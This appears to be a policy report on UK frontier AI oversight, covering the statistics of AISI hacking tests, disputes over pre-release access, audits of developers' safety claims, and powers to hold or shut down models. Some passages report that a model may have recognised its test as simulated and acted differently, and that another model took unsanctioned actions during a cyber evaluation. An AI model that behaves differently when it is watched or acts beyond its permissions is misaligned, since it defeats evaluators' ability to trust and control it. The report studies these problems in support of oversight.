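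### What ten attempts can prove

Most of these results rest on very few runs. Suppose a model fails a hacking test ten times out of ten. If its true success rate were 26%, it would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.05). Statisticians would therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the true rate could be as high as 26%. For *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit is:

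**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For more than about thirty attempts, three divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how many people will use the model. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every thousand tasks. A tester who ran 300 tasks would have about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks, it would do something destructive about a thousand times.

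Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with anything from 26% to 88%. If both versions of Mythos had the same true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version may well be better, but the results on The Last Ones don't prove it. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because 12 out of 12 against none is very unlikely to be luck. Even that score is compatible with a failure rate of around 22%, though this would give a company little protection, because an attacker who failed could try again.

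Three hundred failures on one range provide almost no evidence about how a model would perform on a network with different software, so testers have to divide their time between repeating tasks and trying new ones. AISI has released a tool for this purpose called optstop, which keeps running tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose results are already precise or stable.

### Models that recognise a test, and tools that arrive later

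The formula assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use, which may not be true. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results, since Astra may have detected signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

It is unclear whether this would make the 29.2% figure too low or too high. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, which would lower the figure. It might also attack more freely because the text it has produced treats the targets as fictional, which would raise it. AISI was cautious, and thought it "possible", after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

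Testers can make their simulations more realistic and look in the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This helps, but a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its own results can show, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses the need for ways to audit a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

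Test results also go out of date. A released model may succeed at a task it failed in testing once its developer connects it to new software or customers find better ways of instructing it. AISI stressed that its Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum capabilities and that the true level was probably higher. A success is therefore more informative than a failure, because a model that fails to break into a hardened network might still be able to do it with different testers or tools.

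A regulator should be cautious about treating a test that finds no problems as proof that a model is safe. It should ask how many runs the testers made, what tools the model had, and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

### Access by consent, from 2023 to 2026

AISI began with personal relationships. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At Bletchley that November, the companies agreed to early testing.

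Doubts about that agreement arose within months. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a committee of MPs, expressed concern at "suggestions" that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release. Its report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the next government to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons. The committee did not identify a company or a model, so this is weaker evidence than a confirmed refusal. But the first results AISI published that month did come from models already publicly available. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written at about the same time, argued that new statutory powers should replace the voluntary approach.

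Access then improved a great deal. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The models it missed are harder to identify. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament.

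The clearest gap in AISI's access came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of approved partners without AISI having tested it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. AISI confirmed the gap in a letter, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In the same weeks, AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost pre-release access altogether.

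Evidence of the wider dispute comes more from press reports. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but the White House made no public announcement. The US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

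On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan publicly confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The figure of 17 days without access is the gap between those two press reports. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US, but no official statement confirms a block that broad. Narayan's confirmation doesn't fully settle the matter, because Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zero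 Energy results show that by December AISI had access to a newer OpenAI model with its safeguards disabled. AISI is therefore confirmed to have lost access to only one model, though it was a version of the one that had done so well on AISI's hacking ranges.

Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What an access power would have to specify

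A statutory right of access might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. If the law applied only to models that a developer supplies in the UK, Anthropic would have had no obligation to give AISI access to this one. Parliament could avoid this by giving AISI a right to test any frontier model made by a company that sells another frontier model in the UK, including models that the company uses only internally.

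A legal duty would have changed Anthropic's and OpenAI's position when the White House asked them to hold back. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can go along with such a request and lose nothing. Under a statute, it would have to choose between the request and its standing in the British market, which would give it a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. A statute would not have this effect if US law prevented the company from giving access. In June 2026, for example, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Act should therefore specify what happens when foreign law prevents access. It could, for example, start the waiting period before a British launch only once AISI has the model.

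The law should guarantee AISI a number of working days with a functioning connection, so that a developer can't use up the testing period with technical problems. In a 20-day standstill, 15 days might go to testing and five to discussing the results. This would be enough time to run existing tests but not to create new ones, since Zero Energy took five months to build. AISI would therefore have to prepare its ranges long before it knew which model it would test on them.

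AISI should get access to the version that customers will use and the same model with its safeguards removed, along with the model's internal reasoning. If the law only gave AISI a right to test "the model", a developer could offer an early version and then launch a more capable one. If the developer changes the model during testing, it should have to describe the change and let AISI repeat the affected tests. Access to the weights could be limited to cases where AISI explains in writing why less access would not be enough.

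The Act should require developers to provide enough computing capacity for the test plan, at their own expense up to a fixed limit. At the Zero Energy median of $168 a run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Time is the bigger problem. At 15 hours each, 300 runs would take more than six months one after another, or just over six days if AISI could run 30 at once. Without this requirement, a developer could comply with the law while allowing only one run at a time, which would limit AISI to about 24 runs in 15 days.

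Security duties must also apply to AISI. During an AISI cyber evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated range. According to OpenAI, the agents had live internet access but no explicit rules for using it. AISI identified this as a possible cause, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. A law that forces companies to hand over versions without safeguards should set minimum security standards for the laboratory that receives them, require AISI to tell the developer promptly about any breach, and settle who pays for damage. Good security would also make it harder for the US government to object that sharing models with Britain is risky.

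AISI released a detailed account of Astra's attacks on 28 September, after the model had launched, but the government will not routinely say which models AISI has tested. A sensible rule would require AISI to publish a short statement within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The statement would give the version tested, the level of access, the number of runs and the main results, but leave out methods that would help an attacker. The developer could correct factual errors and ask AISI to withhold a weakness until it was fixed, but could not veto the statement. If AISI found nothing, the statement should include the upper limit from the formula above, because a company could otherwise advertise ten failed attempts as government certification that its model is safe.

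## Independent audits of developers' safety claims

AISI's tests show how a model and its safeguards performed over a few weeks before launch, but not whether the developer kept those safeguards switched on for every customer afterwards, or whether a manager overruled an engineer who wanted another test. Someone has to examine the company's records as well as its model to find that out. The Commons committee wanted its new regulator to have the power to require this kind of independent verification.

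### What makes a review an audit

An auditor starts with a claim and a standard for judging it, gathers evidence, and gives an opinion with a stated level of confidence. An evaluation can be useful without a claim or a standard. For example, testers might report that a model broke into a mock network in 12 of 50 attempts and let readers draw their own conclusions. But suppose the developer has said that the model succeeds less than 10% of the time, and its safety framework bars it from selling a model that succeeds more often. Those 12 successes are evidence that the claim is false and that selling the model breaks the framework. An auditor would then ask why the developer's tests gave a different result.

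Accountants offer two standard levels of assurance. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states that the claim is correct in all important respects. With "limited assurance", the auditor has done less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. A customer who reads "independently audited" on a company's website can't tell which level the company received.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The verification and the evaluation both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

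| Type of audit | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the developer do what its safety framework promises? | It promised to test every update for biological risks but skipped two |
| Adequacy | Would following the framework keep the risk acceptably low? | It tests every update, but only with questions in English |
| Technical verification | Are the reported test results and security measures real? | The block rate it published came from an older filter |

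Compliance is the easiest to judge because the developer has already written the standard. Before an adequacy audit, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Commons committee thought ministers should do this. Technical verification needs specialists who can rerun a biology test or try to steal a model's weights, and few people can do both.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) prefer "review" for a voluntary check against a company's own policy and keep "audit" for more formal work, often to check compliance with legal duties. By these definitions, most outside work for frontier developers so far has been review, and a UK law would turn some of that work into audits.

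### Following one claim through an audit

An auditor could not check a developer's claim that its safeguards "block assistance with biological weapons", because "block" might mean always or usually. The auditor would ask for a more exact claim, for example that since 1 June a filter has stopped at least 99% of requests on a fixed list of dangerous topics, for every customer except 40 approved laboratories. The auditor would assess that claim against the developer's safety framework, which in this example also requires 99%.

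The auditor would first read the framework, the filter's design, the original test results, the list of exempt laboratories and the record of who approved the launch. But documents can be misleading. In 2022 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, announced a £14.4 million fine for KPMG because the firm's staff had misled the regulator's inspectors about past audits, partly by creating meeting minutes after the event. The auditor should therefore compare the documents with automatic computer records, such as when a file was last changed.

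Server logs would show whether the filter was running. If it was off for three days in the year and the auditor checked 12 days chosen at random, the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of picking any of those three days. An automatic record of every day, taken directly from the system, would be better. EY, which audited the German payments company Wirecard, relied for several years on documents from the company and a trustee to confirm large cash balances. It did not check with the bank that supposedly held the money. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

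Interviews can uncover decisions that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the team made the filter less sensitive in August because students complained that it blocked their homework. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management, but warn that some will censor themselves. The auditor should therefore interview staff without a manager present.

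Finally, the auditor would test the filter. It would rerun some of the developer's own questions to check the original result, then ask 200 new ones, some in other languages, to see whether the filter works on questions it was not tuned for. Suppose 14 of the new questions get through. If the true failure rate were 1%, the auditor would expect about two, so 14 is far too many to be explained by chance.

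The auditor could then confirm that the filter ran all year but reject the 99% claim and report that the filter stopped about 93% of the new requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions on which their findings depend, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If the developer replaced the filter in October, it could not keep advertising the auditor's opinion as current.

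In 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio began a real review of a similar claim, examining the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. However, SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

### Levels of assurance, and what reviewers have tried

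Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can see how far an auditor relied on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information and covers the whole organisation. In the biological example, a Level 1 auditor might test the filter and accept the developer's statement that it protects every customer, while a Level 2 auditor would be more likely to ask for the logs.

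At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends research and pilot projects to make them feasible. If a UK law required this kind of certainty in 2027, nobody could provide it.

Homewood and colleagues also describe more and less ambitious audits. In their minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and published policies, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would be cheap, but the public would not learn whether the company had passed. In the comprehensive version, accountants work with specialists every 12 months to examine technical systems and publish a summary. The company delays certain development or deployment decisions until it complies in key areas.

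The comprehensive version also turns the safety framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can check one by one. For example, "We test our models regularly" might become "A team that doesn't report to the product manager runs the full test suite before every release and files the results within five days." Drawing up the list would be useful even before the review began, because it would show which promises are too vague to check.

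The closest things to a full audit so far are reviews by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In a 2025 pilot, METR used non-public evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, used evidence that included five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

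These reviews had a claim, evidence and an opinion. But no public authority had set a standard for how low the risk should be, and METR depended on Anthropic for the non-public evidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

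On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary, one-page agreement has four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

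The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough that one signatory could invite a team to examine its records all year, while another could pay for a short test of one safeguard. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for some of its measures to become law later.

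Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

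Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge these without revealing what they cover. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, and the others have weaker rights. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow reviews, get less information and need permission to publish.

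In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, comparing them to cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate elements of future legislation. It makes sense to keep the two separate. An embedded evaluator may notice in March that staff have stopped reading a monitoring system's alerts, which an auditor who arrives in November could miss. But evaluators who have shared an office with the company's staff for two years may find it harder to write a damning opinion about them.

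### Audits in law

Illinois goes furthest of the three states with frontier AI laws, requiring annual independent audits from January 2028 under SB 315. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, in SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish their frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but does not require an audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

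Two other Californian bills dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let people report misconduct. This register would help customers check who had signed an audit and whether anyone had complained about them, but it would not show whether auditors were competent unless the state also tested them.

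The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and paid them for the ratings. Many of the top-rated securities later collapsed.

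Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to independent external evaluation of their most powerful models, with two main exceptions. They can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The Code also requires them to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their framework and whether it is still adequate, but their own staff can do this, so no outsider has to audit their compliance.

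The UK has a useful model in financial services. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person" on a question they specify. The regulator either nominates or approves the firm's reviewer, or appoints one itself. The firm bears the cost either way, and its contractors have to help the reviewer. Parliament gave Ofcom a similar power over online services in the Online Safety Act 2023.

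With this power, if AISI told a frontier AI regulator about an unrepaired biological filter, the regulator could order a four-week review of the filter by someone who understands both biology and machine learning. The regulator would not have to employ such a person permanently or wait for the next annual audit.

However, a regulator can only commission a review if it knows enough to suspect a problem. A company that hides a problem well might never receive an order. Annual audits look for problems that nobody has suspected, so a UK law should provide for both commissioned reviews and annual audits.

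### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who causes trouble. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

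An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the arrangements for hiring auditors can matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to pay for audits of their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI audit involves much more judgement than a pollution reading, so an auditor would find it easier to be lenient without technically lying.

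The voluntary schemes have not solved this problem. Experts quoted by NDTV were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an evaluator, although Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. This arrangement has some of the same risks as Andersen's consulting work for Enron.

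METR is in a better position because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts free access to models from the companies, and it could not do much of its work without that access.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

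Legislation could secure auditors' authority, because a developer could not withdraw access that the law required. Social ties between auditors and developers are harder to avoid, since most people who understand frontier models have worked at the same few companies or studied with people who have. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the best auditors. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the people who lead the audit and sign the opinion, and let other specialists contribute if they declare their connections. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction.

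Under a UK law, the regulator should keep a panel of approved auditors and assign one to each developer. The developer would pay a set fee to the regulator, which would pay the auditor, and the appointment would end after, say, five years. The developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one that also advises a competitor, but could not reject one for being too strict.

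### Missing standards and too few auditors

Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but there are no comparable rules for how strong an AI model's filter for dangerous biological content should be. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in 2023, covers matters such as whether a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, so a developer could meet it and still sell a dangerous model. Anthropic's certificate under ISO 27001, an information security standard, covers how the company manages security but not how well its model resists misuse.

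Parliament could require audits before standards are perfect. The first audits could check whether a developer followed its own framework, and a short list of facts such as whether it tested the version it released. Audits of whether the framework itself is adequate could follow once ministers have defined unacceptable risks and AISI has published methods for measuring them. Until then, auditors could report obvious gaps in a framework without passing or failing it.

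The shortage of people may last longer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, who welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's six people will struggle to read everything Anthropic produces.

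As a rough illustration, if ten developers each needed 12 auditors for four months a year, the UK would need the equivalent of 40 full-time specialists. That is a small number, but AISI, American regulators and the developers would be trying to hire the same people. The UK could reduce the work by accepting relevant parts of an Illinois audit, provided the UK regulator had approved the auditor.

In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the government's plan to develop the wider profession. The department had estimated the year before that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed about 12,600 people, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. In the roadmap, the department promised to set up a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need,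 and guidance on what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

These are sensible first steps, and the code could later become the basis for professional certification. But most of the work in this market involves auditing ordinary uses of AI, such as checking a recruitment tool for bias. Someone who does that well may know nothing about pathogens or how to protect model weights. The roadmap also gives auditors no right to enter a frontier developer's offices. SCL noted that the Commons committee hopes AI assurance will become a major British export. A legal duty to undergo audits would probably increase demand more than a voluntary code would.

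### Secrecy and security

An auditor who has seen how a company guards its model weights has information that could help a thief steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

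Other industries have ways to limit the danger. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents in a locked room at the company, and the company can restrict each auditor to what their task requires and log every file they open. These precautions make an audit slower and more expensive, but they are much easier to justify than keeping auditors out.

Deciding what auditors may publish is more difficult. According to NDTV, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that a company considers secret may also be essential to judging a risk. For example, if a developer changed a model's architecture so that less of its reasoning appeared as readable text, a safety claim that depended on monitoring that text would be weaker, but an auditor who couldn't see the architecture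 might not know why. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

A UK law could give the regulator the full audit report and the public a summary. The summary would include the auditor's opinion, the evidence used and any access the company refused. The regulator, not the company, should decide disputes about redactions. The summary would also help competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, and without the summary they would have to guess whether those rivals keep their promises.

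Regulators can also be too secretive. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a skilled-person review of how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland treated struggling small businesses. It received the final report in 2016 but published only summaries. MPs on the Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018. A frontier AI law should therefore set a deadline for publishing each summary, perhaps 60 days after the audit ends, with extra time only for a weakness the developer is still fixing.

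### Passing an audit without being safe

KPMG audited Carillion, a British construction and services company, every year for the company's 19 years. It approved Carillion's accounts in March 2017. Four months later Carillion announced that contracts were worth £845 million less than it had said, and in January 2018 it collapsed. The Financial Reporting Council later fined KPMG £21 million for failures that included not challenging management's figures. Anyone who relied on the audits would have been worse informed than someone who knew that nobody had checked the accounts.

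The same could happen with AI. A developer might complete all 12 tests in its framework and pass a compliance audit, even though none of the tests covered an ability its latest model had gained. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, an auditor who confirmed that Anthropic met them all would falsely reassure the public.

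Audits may also lead some engineers to discuss their worries only in person, because they know an outsider will read their messages. The law should therefore require developers to keep certain records, such as test results, safety objections and the reasons for overruling them, so that a missing record is itself a breach.

Auditors need to be free to choose their own tests and follow a problem outside the original plan, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They should also have to tell the regulator about a serious danger as soon as they find it, even if the company has broken no rule. Auditors of UK banks must already report certain serious matters to the regulators. An AI auditor who discovered in February that a filter had stopped working would then report it immediately instead of waiting for the annual report in December.

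## Powers to delay, restrict or refuse a release

An auditor who finds that a model's filter for dangerous biological content has stopped working can tell the regulator at once, but the warning achieves little if the regulator cannot act on it. The regulator's powers could range from questioning the developer to withdrawing a product used by millions of people. If the law provided only the strongest powers, the regulator would often do nothing, because most problems would not justify using them.

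### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The table shows one way a UK law could arrange these powers. The suggested time limits would fit a standstill of 20 working days.

| Power | Legal test | Burden of proof | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for more information | A notice or test leaves a relevant question open | Regulator explains why it needs the answer | Five working days to reply | To a tribunal, over relevance or legal privilege |
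| Conditions on release | A serious risk that the condition would reduce | Regulator | Six months, renewable | To a tribunal, with the conditions in force meanwhile |
| Temporary hold | Reasonable grounds to suspect a severe risk | Regulator shows grounds for suspicion only | 20 working days, extendable once | To a tribunal, which hears it within a week |
| Refusal | A risk above the limit ministers have set, which no condition would reduce enough | Regulator for hosted models, developer for open weights | New decision within 20 working days if the developer offers new evidence | Full rehearing by a tribunal |
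| Suspension of a running service | Reasonable belief that the service is causing severe harm or is about to | Regulator | 14 days, unless a judge extends it | To the High Court, within days |
| Prohibition of a class of systems | No developer can make such systems acceptably safe | Ministers, to Parliament | Parliament votes again after two years | Judicial review |

A hold needs a lower standard of proof than a refusal because the regulator imposes it while still investigating. Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a certain attack, but in AISI's tests the model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs. That would justify a hold while AISI finds out why the results differ, but it might not justify a refusal, since the filters on the public version could still stop the attack.

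The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, any gap in testing favours the developer. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, that may be impossible. Ruling out even a one-in-a-thousand failure rate would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a critic could always suggest another situation to test. It makes sense to put the burden on the regulator when a mistake is reversible and on the developer when it isn't.

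Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can issue a notice that gives an employer time to correct a breach, or one that immediately stops an activity that risks serious injury. An appeal automatically suspends the first kind of notice, but the second stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal can consider evidence obtained after the notice was issued. In that case, an inspector had judged corroded stairways on a North Sea platform unsafe, and Chevron later had the metal tested and showed that it was strong enough. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could run more tests while its release was on hold and take the results to the tribunal.

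Suspension is harder on customers because they already depend on the service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026), and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Americans therefore lost access too, for almost three weeks. A UK order should state which users may keep the service and for how long. A hospital, for example, might need two days to go back to its old booking system.

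The AI Act already allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the Commission does not approve models before release.

### The shutdown amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let ministers give themselves the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that the AI system helped to cause this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and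 rehearse a shutdown.

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said the amendment would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text gives this claim little support. It applies only after an AI system has contributed to the compromise of a network, and only if that system is available to essential services or a substantial number of people in the UK. Training a dangerous model in a British data centre would not meet these conditions. Nor would a chatbot that explained how to make a pathogen, because it would not have compromised a network.

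The right to apply to the High Court, which could award compensation, is also narrow. The amendment gives this right to companies that face enforcement action over a suspected offence, such as failing to install shutdown equipment, but doesn't expressly extend it to data centres that receive an emergency order. Their operators could still seek judicial review. The court would decide whether the minister acted lawfully, and would not normally reconsider whether the shutdown was wise.

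Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment, which was among the proposals for debate on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Peers called for similar powers in September (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off".

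If an AI system in a Slough data centre were attacking hospitals, a UK shutdown power could stop the attack, at least until someone moved the system. The government is right that this power would not stop an attacker who uses a model running in Virginia. The minister should have to target the AI system first where possible, because closing the whole data centre could also cut off banks and hospitals that use it.

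Ministers tabled a different amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not comply. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

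Miller's opinion piece *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in late November, describes something narrower, a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Neither commentator describes a power to hold or refuse a release.

### The case for prior approval

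Prior approval is the only one of these arrangements that stops a launch even when nobody has found a problem. The argument for it has four premises: some harms are irreversible, developers do not bear all of the damage themselves, tests can detect the danger in advance, and a regulator can judge the tests.

The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to require approval for open-weight models and models that pose severe biological risks, but a much weaker reason to require it for every frontier model. The spread of an engineered virus or of downloaded model weights can be irreversible, but a developer can often fix a model on its own servers within hours. Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm if criminals find a software flaw before defenders get the model that would have revealed it.

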